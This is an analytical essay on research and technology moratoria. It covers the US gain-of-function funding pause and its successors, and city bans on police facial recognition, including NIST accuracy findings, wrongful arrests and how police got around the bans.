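Critics of the pause expected risky research to continue elsewhere. It could continue abroad, with private money, under another description or by exemption, and the evidence differs for each.

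Much gain-of-function work was done abroad. Undark cites a 2023 review which found that scientists with US affiliations contributed roughly half of the published studies, though most of those studies were harmless. A single figure cannot show whether the foreign share grew after October 2014, as it would have if the pause had displaced research. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, told Undark that restrictions could shift virology to countries with weaker rules, but he was describing a future risk and did not point to a project that had already moved.

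Baric's team worked with Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan Institute of Virology on a hybrid bat coronavirus, and did the experiments in North Carolina at biosafety level 3. Shi's laboratory went on growing bat coronaviruses at level 2, which is less strict, and Baric later told Congress that this was irresponsible. The pause did not send the work to Wuhan, because Shi had been studying these viruses for years before it began. But the example shows that an experiment can be riskier in one laboratory than in another, and moving it to the riskier one does more harm than leaving it where it is.

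Privately funded research is harder to assess because hardly anyone tracked it. The pause did not bind privately funded researchers, and P3CO covered only projects seeking money from HHS. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of the research, reports the advisory board's view that privately funded work of this type happened largely out of sight. Without counts of this work from before and after the pause, nobody can say whether scientists switched to private funders.

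Exempted work is the easiest route to document, because Collins counted the ten projects involved. The exemptions are better described as a narrowing of the pause than as displacement, because officials had examined those projects and decided that the country needed them.

### The dispute over Wuhan

The fiercest argument is about work that continued because officials decided the pause did not cover it. In 2014, a few months before the pause, NIH began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan institute.

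In 2016, NIH staff questioned whether planned experiments with hybrid bat viruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that the hybrids were unlikely to be more dangerous, and NIH agreed to let the work proceed. But it required the researchers to stop those experiments and inform the agency at once if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the virus it was based on.

This rule was thoughtful because it replaced a forecast with a measurement. The pause had depended on predicting what an experiment would produce, and virologists disagreed about those predictions. The rule's weakness was that NIH relied on the grantee to report the result. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than mice infected with the original virus, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018.

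Whether this was gain-of-function research depends on the definition. NIH held that the work fell outside the pause and outside P3CO because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. Critics answered that a scientist who combines parts of two coronaviruses to see whether the result can infect human cells should anticipate that it might. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, partly conceded the point to a House committee in May 2024, saying that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not in the regulatory sense. The two sides agreed on most of the facts about the experiments but disputed how likely a bad result had to be before the rules applied. GAO wanted HHS to answer that question in writing.

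The bat viruses in these studies were only distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The origin of the pandemic remains unsettled. Mainstream scientific opinion favours natural spillover from animals, while several US agencies, including the CIA, favour a laboratory origin with low or moderate confidence, according to The New Atlantis.

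### What the stop cost, and what the research delivered

Accounts of what scientists lost between 2014 and 2017 are mostly anecdotal. Undark says the pause held up projects at numerous laboratories, and CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that researchers were relieved and ready to resume. Accounts of the reviews that followed are more detailed. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, described colleagues who had to halt work on flu or coronaviruses for up to six months while officials assessed the risk, a serious delay for a doctoral student with a few years to finish. Sutton stopped planning gain-of-function experiments.

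How much the public lost depends on how valuable the experiments would have been. Defenders of such experiments point to their use in bird flu surveillance. Kawaoka and Fouchier had found different mutations, but the important ones were all in the same surface protein and had similar effects. Sutton says scientists now check that protein in new H5N1 strains and give priority to strains with the worrying changes when they assess risk and develop vaccines.

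Lipsitch doubts that this matters much. Viruses in the wild face different pressures from viruses in a laboratory and may evolve differently, and in Lipsitch's view the ferret studies produced nothing useful for developing countermeasures against H5N1 in people. Imperiale, who is more supportive of the research, thinks it significant that scientists have so rarely found such an experiment necessary.

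Defenders and critics of the ferret studies could both be right. A list of mutations can help an official decide which strains to examine first even if it contributes nothing to a vaccine. Testing how useful the list is would require checking whether strains with the listed changes later proved more dangerous than strains without them. That is not yet possible with H5N1, which still does not spread easily among people. H7N9 does not support the defenders' case either. Human cases dwindled after China began vaccinating chickens in 2017, which did not require knowing which mutations might help the virus spread.

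### The 2024 policy and the second stop

COVID-19 reopened the debate over the rules. In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy that replaced a short list of dangerous pathogens with broad categories and gave more detail about which experiments needed review. Inglesby, who had criticised Gryphon's study, called the policy "a big and important step forward" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Agencies and universities had a year to prepare.

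Their preparation was wasted, because on 5 May 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His executive order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. In June it said it would terminate projects in countries of concern, such as China, and suspend the others, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Grantees had until the end of the month to report any work that met the definition.

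NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article says scientists objected because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, and complained that the suspensions included antibody studies with no direct connection to a dangerous pathogen. The June 2025 notice covered any infectious agent or toxin that an experiment might make more harmful or more transmissible, whereas the 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus.

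The government missed its early September 2025 deadline for the replacement policy, as the magazine Reason (2025) reported that month. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright, which NIH's director described as a first. A single independent body will review doubtful projects from all agencies, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

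The suspended projects did not restart when the policy came out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps them on hold until the agency issues its own guidance and the review body is set up. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, while another gives them 180. NIH is using the shorter deadline, which passed in mid-November. In late November, 17 months after NIH suspended the projects, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed the guidance as pending and the projects as paused.

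### What the second stop took from the first

| | 2014 pause | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any enhanced pathogen that meets the test below | Any biological agent or toxin |
| Test | Likely to become more harmful, or more transmissible by air, in mammals | Likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow |
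| Consequence | No new federal money, with exemptions | Review of each project | No federal money |
| Risk study ordered | Yes | No | No |

Little of the definition in the 2026 policy comes from the review of 2014 to 2016. Its seven outcomes, such as increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or altering the range of hosts it can infect, repeat a list in the 2017 framework almost word for word. That list came from a federal policy on research that others could misuse, issued in March 2012, before the funding pause. In 2017, reviewers used the list to see where to take extra care with pathogens that had already met the two-part test. The 2026 policy drops that test and uses the list itself to decide what the government may fund, subject to a judgement about "significant negative societal consequences".

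That reverses the review's most useful finding, that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. Most tuberculosis projects seem unlikely to have met the board's test of wide and uncontrollable spread. Lipsitch, who has long sought tighter rules, said the new ones could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" depending on how officials apply them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

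The policy does seem to respond to the failures of P3CO. Under P3CO, a funding agency decided whether to refer its own projects. Now researchers must state in writing whether their work meets the definition, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they state that it does not. Universities that take federal money must also report each year any such research they do with other funds. If they comply, the government will for the first time have figures on one of the main routes of displacement, although agencies will treat the reports as proprietary information and outsiders may never see them. Officials learned these lessons about administration from audits and from Wuhan, after the first pause had ended.

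No study accompanied the second stop. The executive order set a deadline for new rules, and the resulting policy calls for annual reports and a review at least every four years, but it does not commission research into accidents or human error. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology came closer than the policy to addressing this old gap, arguing for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibition. Knowing which facilities and what training would help would require the measurements that Casagrande asked for in 2016. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS does not even disclose how many of its projects involve these pathogens.

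### Can one country's rules matter?

A common objection to all such controls is that the United States cannot bind other countries. About two dozen countries now have laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level. Donald Burke, an epidemiologist who used to run a high-containment laboratory, thinks an accidental release is more likely outside the United States than inside it. If he is right, halting research only in the United States could remove the safer part of the world's research and leave the rest.

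American funding gives the US more influence over foreign research than the reply implies. NIH helped to pay for both Fouchier's experiments in Rotterdam and the bat virus studies in Wuhan, so its decisions affected both. The 2026 policy bars federal money for life sciences research in countries of concern and requires foreign laboratories elsewhere to meet American safety standards. The safety requirement gives laboratories a reason to become safer, but the funding ban gives up whatever influence the money had bought. NIH could set its tenfold limit on the Wuhan hybrids only because it was paying for them. Supporters of the ban can answer that the limit did little good if nobody in Washington learned of the results in time.

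Journals can influence more researchers than funders can, because scientists everywhere want to publish in the leading ones. In 2012 the American advisory board's first recommendation delayed a paper from a Dutch laboratory as well as one from Wisconsin. But editors see a manuscript only after the experiment is over, so refusing to publish it can't prevent an accident during that experiment. A refusal can still keep the methods from spreading and make similar projects less attractive. The 2026 policy only suggests that editors "consider" a stricter review of such papers.

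## What US cities banned, and what they learned about facial recognition

Between 2019 and 2021, about two dozen US cities passed laws against police use of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in the next two years. The federal pause on virus research included a study of the risk, but most of these city laws did not. The research on facial recognition that appeared in the same years came from other sources.

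### How police search for a face

A detective starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the photographs in a database, and scores how similar each one is. Most photographs in police databases are mugshots, the head of the National Sheriffs' Association said in an interview for *States push back against use of facial recognition by police* (Smyth, 2021).

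Facial recognition software can be set to return only candidates who reach a minimum score. An airline that boards passengers by face sets a minimum, and the software returns nobody who scores below it. Detectives usually search without one. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that an investigative search always returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, and a person decides whether any of them is the right one. If the wanted person is not in the database, all 50 are wrong.

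A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the examiner. Suppose police run 100 searches, and the culprit is in the database in 60 of them. Software that lists the right face 90% of the time will list 54 culprits. In the other 40 searches, an examiner who wrongly picks someone a quarter of the time will produce 10 false leads. Software that lists the right face 99% of the time would list about five more culprits, but the examiner would still produce the 10 false leads.

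The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' ordinance *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) predicts that facial recognition software will "exacerbate racial injustice" and threaten people's freedom from "continuous government monitoring". These were the two main worries behind the bans. The first is largely about errors that affect some groups more than others, which tests can measure. The second would grow as the software became more accurate, because software that seldom misses a face is better for tracking people around a city.

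An audit can supply some facts about surveillance. Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, headed off a restrictive law by investigating how officials used the state's image database. He reported finding no mass surveillance or political targeting. Freddy Martinez, who runs a digital rights group in Chicago, told Smyth that this did not reassure him. Martinez thinks police should not have such a tool at all, and an audit of past searches could not answer that objection.

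How to judge the cities depends partly on why they objected to facial recognition. A council that objects to an accurate system as much as to an inaccurate one has little reason to pay for accuracy tests, since no result would change its vote.

### What the laws forbade

| | San Francisco, 2019 | Boston, 2020 | Portland, Oregon, 2020 | Baltimore, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | City departments | City departments and their contractors | City bureaus, and private businesses open to the public | Residents, businesses and most city agencies, but not police |
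| Main exceptions | Results nobody asked for; built-in features nobody uses | Evidence about a specific crime that the city did not request | Unlocking devices; for businesses, complying with other laws | Doorbell cameras at private homes |
| Reporting | Yearly certification and a log of unrequested results | None | One self-assessment by each bureau | Yearly list of surveillance purchases and their uses |
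| End date | None | None | For bureaus, when the city adopts data rules; none for businesses | December 2022 |
| Study ordered | None | None | None | Task force planned |

San Francisco's departments may not obtain, keep, access or use facial recognition software, or any information that comes from it. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt their investigations by certifying that they need a tool. The Board of Supervisors later let departments keep phones and other devices with a built-in face feature, as long as nobody uses the feature and the department certifies this every year. For other surveillance technology, the 2019 ordinance requires a yearly report that includes crime statistics to help the board judge whether the tool works. A department cannot file such a report on a tool it may not use, so the city would learn nothing from these reports about facial recognition, the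 one technology it had rejected outright.

Boston's law has stronger penalties but requires even less information, since nobody has to report anything. Residents can sue, the city pays their legal fees if they win, and an employee who breaks the law may lose their job. According to the Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020), the police department was not using facial recognition anyway, because it considered the software unreliable. Its representatives mainly wanted to be sure the department could keep a video analysis program with the face feature switched off.

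Portland's ban went furthest. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus* notes that tests for bias were improving, but that cities had no formal certification process to rely on. It forbids bureaus to acquire, "evaluate" or use the technology, or to have an outsider use it on the city's behalf. Bureaus therefore could not legally test how often the software misidentified people.

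Portland's ban on facial recognition by city bureaus is closer to a moratorium than the laws in San Francisco and Boston, because it lasts only until the city adopts a general framework for data and privacy. Like the 2014 virus pause, it ends with a set of rules, and the ordinance does not require any finding about errors. It did require each bureau to check within 90 business days whether its staff were using facial recognition, and to make the answer available to the public. Such an inventory is useful for oversight but does not show how often the software is wrong. The city was slower to inventory its surveillance tools in general. In 2023 the City of Portland acknowledged that in most cases its bureaus did not know enough about how they or their vendors used such technologies. According to the city, a resolution that year ordered a register that would include methods for assessing effectiveness,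 with a first report due in March 2024.

A second Portland ordinance covers shops, restaurants and other private businesses open to the public. Anyone injured by a violation can claim their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is more. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* presents the ban as protection while claims about privacy "are being assessed", but does not name anyone to assess them. A city impact statement noted that few local businesses of this kind used the technology. Larger companies still cared about the precedent. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reports that Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying against the measure, the first time it had lobbied the city.

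Baltimore's law was a true moratorium, and its sponsor was open about wanting to learn from it. Councilmember Kristerfer Burnett argued that the city needed a pause to get a handle on how people were using facial recognition, and that only then could lawmakers make an informed decision (Route Fifty's *What One City Hopes to Learn by Pausing Use of Facial Recognition* (2021)). A task force would consider rules for future use, or a permanent ban. But the law could not reach the user whom people worried about most. The police department was a state agency, so the ordinance did not apply to it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Baltimore City's Ban on Facial Recognition Now in Effect* (2021) explains. (Route Fifty adds that the law kept the police from buying new facial recognition technology. The department made the same complaint.)

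The ordinance and the task force were also separate measures. SecurityInfoWatch's *Baltimore City Council passes facial recognition ban* describes a resolution, introduced the same week, to set up the task force. The City of Baltimore's *Annual report and assessment* requires a yearly report on what agencies bought and how they used it, but not on accuracy. Burnett said the moratorium ran out because "there isn't political will to maintain a permanent ban", and Baltimore Beat's *Baltimore could see more surveillance as facial recognition technology moratorium ends* mentions no task force finding on either side of the argument. Biometric Update's *Baltimore considers bills to restrict facial recognition use by police, businesses* reports that council members then proposed an accuracy evaluation and yearly reports on police searches, which would have been useful work to do during the year-and-a-half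 moratorium.

### What the accuracy tests found

The best evidence on uneven errors came from NIST's December 2019 study. Grother and colleagues ran 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using mugshots and pictures from visas, immigration applications and border crossings. By sex, age, and race or country of birth, they counted false positives, where the software matches two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two pictures of the same person.

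False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by a factor of less than three. False positives were most common for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the photographs used in training are part of the cause. With US mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians and were also raised for African American and Asian people. Women had more false positives than men. But some very accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so the problem was not inherent in the technology.

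This was new knowledge about risk. NIST pointed out that nobody had previously studied group differences in searches of a whole database. Grother and colleagues say they were motivated by a Georgetown University report and earlier academic studies of bias, and their work was the third report from a testing programme already under way. Their account suggests that San Francisco's ban did not prompt the research.

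The study by Grother and colleagues bears less directly on police work than many people have assumed. In an investigative search, the software returns 50 candidates no matter who is in the picture, so they call the gap in false positives "immaterial" there. The result depends on how well the examiner chooses among the candidates, and they cite research showing that some people do this badly even with unlimited time. They did not measure the rate of human error themselves, and that rate was also the missing figure in the case of virus laboratories.

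The group gaps matter wherever an operator sets a minimum score, and they persist. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports on searches of a database of about 350,000 people. Its highlighted examples include a false alarm rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and one about 19 times as high for West African women. In another, the gap is no more than threefold.

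Part of such a gap comes from who is in the database. NIST's database had 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, which gave the software 3.4 times as many chances to find a false match for an East Asian woman. If false matches nearly always involve people of the same sex and region, adjusting for the number of people in each group reduces the gap from 200 times to about 60. The same adjustment increases the other gap from 19 times to about 50, because the database had only 10,675 West African women. For this reason, NIST warns that its figures do not carry over to other databases. A police force whose mugshots over-represent one group will produce more false matches for that group, even with software that treats every pair of faces alike.

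Overall accuracy has improved a great deal. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from June 2026, Grother (2026) said that a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, their photo there is not too old, and the search image is unaltered and reasonably good. Grother demonstrated the improvement by adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people. Algorithms from about 2023 could find the portrait from a picture with his head turned 60 degrees, and 2026 algorithms could find it from a full profile. The change is striking, though a test on one man's holiday photos doesn't establish an error rate.

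Grother's conditions exclude many of the images detectives have to work with. NIST's older *FRTE Demographics* page attributes false positives mainly to people who look alike, and associates bad photography with missed matches. Grother added in a 2026 talk that very small images, such as a face 32 pixels wide, can also get high scores against the wrong person, which could mislead an examiner. The large NIST tests of group differences used portraits and border photographs, so they provide little evidence about blurred stills from shop cameras.

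A city could have filled part of this gap cheaply by using old cases in which fingerprints or DNA had already identified the person on camera. It could have run the stills through the software and asked trained examiners to pick one of the resulting candidates or reject them all. A few hundred such cases would show how often examiners choose an innocent person, and whether that happens more with certain groups or below a certain image quality. Boston and San Francisco would have needed an exception to their laws to run this study, and Portland had explicitly ruled out evaluation.

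### What the wrongful arrests taught

The clearest evidence of harm came from places where police kept using the software. The first cases to get wide attention were in Detroit, which has no ban, and New Jersey. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail over an assault after the software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. A white grandmother in Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home.

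These cases are more useful for learning how to prevent wrongful arrests than for estimating how often they happen. In each, police had a reason to doubt the match and arrested the person anyway. In some investigations, officers made suggestive remarks that led a witness to confirm the software's choice, so the witness's identification was not independent evidence. A department that learned from this would reject poor images, forbid arrests based on a match alone, and assign the witness procedure to an officer who does not know which person the software picked. The Federation of American Scientists favours strict protocols like these. It cautions that having a person check the result is not enough, because the software is often better than people at matching faces and makes its mistakes on the hardest ones.

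The nine known errors are a minimum. Wrongly accused people can complain about the software only if they know that police used it, and often they don't. According to The Markup, Miami police wrote in arrest reports only that they had identified protesters by "investigative means", and even defence lawyers learned of the searches from journalists. There is also no national count of searches from which to calculate an error rate. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in the first five years of use, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so nine known errors nationwide could mean that errors are rare or that most stay hidden.

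The bans presumably protected some residents of San Francisco and Boston from such arrests, though not many if the police there were not using the software. But the knowledge of how these arrests happen came from the arrests of people in other cities.

### Did the bans make an experiment?

Researchers could compare how crime and arrests changed after the bans began in the two dozen cities that had them and the thousands that did not. That comparison would measure the effect of facial recognition only if the bans changed what police did, and in the best-known cities they barely did. San Francisco's police had stopped testing the technology in 2017, two years before the ban, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Boston's police were not using it, and both departments ran few or no searches of their own before or after their bans. Some police forces under a ban still received results from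 other agencies.

The comparison cities raise the same difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 10% of US police departments use facial recognition. Cities without a ban therefore usually do not use the software either, so comparing one with Boston would usually mean comparing two places where detectives do not use it.

Adoption by police is a better thing to study than bans, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Baltimore Beat cites unnamed studies that found arrests of Black people rose and arrests of white people fell when police used biometric data. But departments choose whether to buy such tools, and one that buys them while sending more officers into Black neighbourhoods might have made more arrests there even without them. Arrest totals also don't show whether police caught the right person. A rise could come from false matches, from solving more crimes, or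 from officers running more searches for Black suspects.

New Orleans repealed its ban in July 2022, and a report then covered the police department's facial recognition searches from October 2022 to July 2023. Officers made 15 requests, all for Black suspects. One was cancelled and one broke department policy. The other 13 searches produced five possible identities, two of which the police judged to be bad matches, and none led to an arrest. Thirteen searches are far too few to give an error rate, but the requests show that a large racial imbalance can arise before the software compares any faces, and improving the algorithm would not correct that.

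They also show why effects on violent crime are so hard to detect in one city. Baltimore has had more than 300 homicides a year. If these happened independently, chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 17, and real totals vary more than that. Three plausible leads in nine months could not produce a change large enough to distinguish from this variation, even if each one put a killer in prison.

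Supporters of the technology mostly cite totals and stories. Besides New York's arrests, the Federation of American Scientists mentions 100 arrests in London with mounted cameras and almost 3,000 missing children identified in New Delhi, and the sheriffs' association has compiled examples of solved murders. Many of these successes are probably real, but they do not show how many of the same people detectives would have found by other means. That number is needed to work out what is lost under a ban.

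A proper comparison would need records of when each department began and stopped searching, how many searches it ran or requested from others, and what happened to each lead. It would also need arrests by race and offence for several years before and after the change. Suitable comparison cities would be ones that already used the software and whose councils narrowly rejected a ban. None of the four laws in the table required police to keep all these records, though San Francisco's log of unrequested results would have helped.

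A trial inside one department would give a clearer answer than any comparison of cities. For each serious crime that left a usable picture, the department would choose at random whether detectives could run a facial recognition search immediately or only after, say, 60 days of ordinary work. The difference between the two sets of cases would show how many crimes the software helped to solve and how many innocent people it brought under suspicion. A council could make this trial the only exception to a moratorium. The trial would involve some surveillance, so a council that objects to surveillance itself may reasonably refuse it.

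### The companies' own moratoria

Amazon, Microsoft and IBM stopped supplying facial recognition software to police in 2020, during the protests against police violence. In June, Amazon suspended police use of its software, Rekognition, for one year and said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules.

Amazon had thus asked for legislation rather than research, but Congress did not pass any. In May 2021, when the one-year moratorium was nearly over, Smyth reported that there were still no federal restrictions like those in the cities. That month, without the legislation it had sought, Amazon extended the moratorium with no new end date, which made it much closer to a ban.

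Amazon could have chosen a condition that did not depend on Congress. NIST tests facial recognition software free of charge and accepts it from developers anywhere in the world. Amazon could have promised to stay out of the police market until its algorithm had passed such a test, with differences between demographic groups below a stated level, and an outside laboratory had tried it on poor-quality images. The company would then have had a specific question to answer during the year, whatever Congress did. This would not have satisfied people who feared an accurate system, but Smyth attributes the three companies' decision to complaints about false identifications, which tests can address.

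Amazon's withdrawal probably had little effect on police. Most departments already bought from lesser-known firms that specialise in police contracts. Clearview AI, which searches photographs taken from the internet, went on selling to police. In 2021 the American Civil Liberties Union said in a lawsuit that Clearview had collected 3 billion images. The company now claims more than 70 billion.

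## How police got around the facial recognition bans, and how some bans ended

A city's ban applies only to that city's employees, so a detective barred from running a face search can send the photograph to someone outside the city government who is allowed to run one. In January 2021 The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still use results obtained by others: Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda in California, Madison in Wisconsin, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts.

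That review established what officials thought the laws allowed, but not how often police used those allowances. MacMillan (2024) published the first counts in The Washington Post that May, based on police records from two of the largest cities with a ban. Police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force, and San Francisco's police had asked outsiders for at least five searches.

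### Who ran the searches

The Austin council's 2020 resolution has no obvious loophole, because it forbids city employees to use either the software or any information obtained from it, unless the city manager approves an exception for imminent danger. But police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, had an account with Clearview AI, and word spread among Austin detectives that one Leander officer would run searches for them. Between May 2022 and January 2024 the detectives asked for a search at least six times. Leander sent results in at least seven more cases, though it is unclear whether anybody had asked for them. Two men the searches had picked out were awaiting trial when MacMillan's article appeared, and one of them said he was innocent. Austin's police department said nobody had authorised the searches, and began a review.

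San Francisco officers requested facial recognition searches from police in neighbouring Daly City and from a fusion centre, an office where local, state and federal agencies share information. None of the five searches returned a match. The department admitted to MacMillan that the requests had broken the city's ordinance, but the city did not penalise it.

A fusion centre may also run a search that nobody requested. In 2020 San Francisco police circulated a picture of a man suspected of firing a gun, and the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center ran it through its software and sent back a name, although the police said several officers had already recognised him. The centre's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that it does this with every identification request and that the city's ban does not apply to it. Chesa Boudin, then the district attorney, refused to rely on the match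 in court. Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches Are Turning Good Evidence Into Illegally-Obtained* proposed a simple remedy, flagging bulletins from cities with bans so that analysts would not search for those faces. Boudin later alleged that the police routinely used bulletins to obtain searches they could deny requesting, which the department called an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

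Pittsburgh's ban exempts technology that another government body operates. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the ban under protest, told colleagues that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and had no control over it. Alameda's assistant city manager testified that the city could draw on the FBI's software during a crime spree. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security plans to issue local police with the facial recognition technology that immigration agents use. This newer federal route may matter more, because an officer with the app would not need another department's help.

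Private companies are the remaining source of facial recognition results. Madison's police said they could accept results from businesses, while Easthampton's said they could accept them only from other police agencies. Northampton's chief thought both sources were allowed. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that Northampton's law forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and contains no exceptions. Even a department that wants to comply may struggle, since a shop's security staff can give police a name without explaining how they got it.

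Pittsburgh's council could delete the exemption in its ban, but better drafting would not have helped much in Austin and San Francisco, where the wording was already strict and officers ignored it.

### Project NOLA

The largest known private operator is in New Orleans, where the council had repealed its ban in July 2022 and allowed police to search for suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) describes the official procedure. A detective sends a still image to a state fusion centre in Baton Rouge, where trained examiners compare it with a database. The centre reports a match only if at least two examiners agree. The police must later give the council details of each search. The ordinance forbids using the technology as a general "surveillance tool" for tracking people in public.

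Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, runs a nonprofit called Project NOLA that has access to about 5,000 cameras on private property across the city. In 2022 or early 2023 (accounts vary), it began adding live facial recognition to some of them, and about 200 now have it. The software compares passers-by with a watch list that Lagarde's staff compile. When it found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

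Project NOLA claimed that these cameras had played a role in at least 34 arrests by May 2025. The official procedure, which the council had approved, had led to one arrest since October 2022. The Post could not verify the 34, and a police sergeant said that Lagarde sometimes exaggerated the technology's part in a case. But even if only a third of the claims were sound, the private network would have contributed to about eleven arrests. Investigators had complained that the official procedure was slow and often produced no match, which probably explains much of the private network's appeal.

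None of the Project NOLA cases appeared in the department's mandatory reports to the council. The city's district attorney, Jason Williams, defended the arrangement by comparing a call from Lagarde to one from a resident who sees a crime through her window. The comparison fits unsolicited tips, but not a 2024 case in which a detective investigating a stolen phone approached Lagarde with stills of the thief. Lagarde searched for the man's clothing, found a clearer view of his face, and used facial recognition to suggest a name. The detective confirmed the name using photographs on social media and obtained a warrant. A few days later, the cameras detected the man and sent an alert to police, who arrested him. Police credited Lagarde with helping in their report but did not mention facial recognition.

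In April 2025 the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, stopped the automatic alerts until she could be sure they were legal. She also began a review of how many officers had used them, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches were wrong. This was a small moratorium with a useful study attached, but almost at once Project NOLA's staff, who still received the alerts, were passing locations to police by phone, text and email. In December, Lagarde told NPR that he was still sending the city's police "unsolicited" tips and running searches for state and federal agencies (*Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, 2025).

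Police solicited some of the contact. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, an ACLU article (Stanley, 2026), cites emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025. A privacy researcher who obtained the emails filed complaints, which the department dismissed, saying such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley presumes the practice continued into 2026 but acknowledges having no proof, and does not mention any results from Kirkpatrick's review. The camera network was still running in August 2026, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*.

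### How big was the leak?

Thirteen and five searches are small numbers for big cities. The table compares them with figures from two cities where police could legally run such searches. The New Orleans figure covers only official requests in the nine months after October 2022. The Long Beach figure comes from Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing*, which reports more than 4,000 searches there between 2009 and 2020. The rates use 2020 census populations.

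| City | Ban in force? | Known searches | Per year | Per year per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Beach, California | No | 4,000 in 12 years | 333 | 71 |
| New Orleans | No, but strict limits | 15 in 9 months | 20 | 5 |
| Austin | Yes | 13 in 21 months | 7 | 0.8 |
| San Francisco | Yes | 5 in 2 years | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Austin's known rate is about a seventh of the official rate in New Orleans and about a ninetieth of the rate in Long Beach. Long Beach is an extreme comparison because its officers reportedly searched for many lawful protesters and entered no case numbers. The New Orleans rate may be too low for a fair comparison because it leaves out Project NOLA. A city of Austin's size without a ban would probably have a rate between the two.

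The counts for Austin and San Francisco are minimums. MacMillan's Austin figure comes mostly from emails with one suburb, Leander, so it would miss requests made by phone and searches run by other forces. San Francisco's comes from the police department's own report to the city. Officers everywhere seldom mention face searches in police reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about them. In New Orleans, where outsiders could check the official record against another source, it had left out nearly all use of facial recognition. *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* (2025), a June opinion article in The Lens, compared Project NOLA's public posts about alerting officers with the department's replies that it had no records of using facial recognition.

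Still, Austin's officers would need to have made about six unrecorded searches for every known one to reach even the official rate in New Orleans. That is plausible, but they would need to have made about 90 to reach the rate in Long Beach, which is hard to believe.

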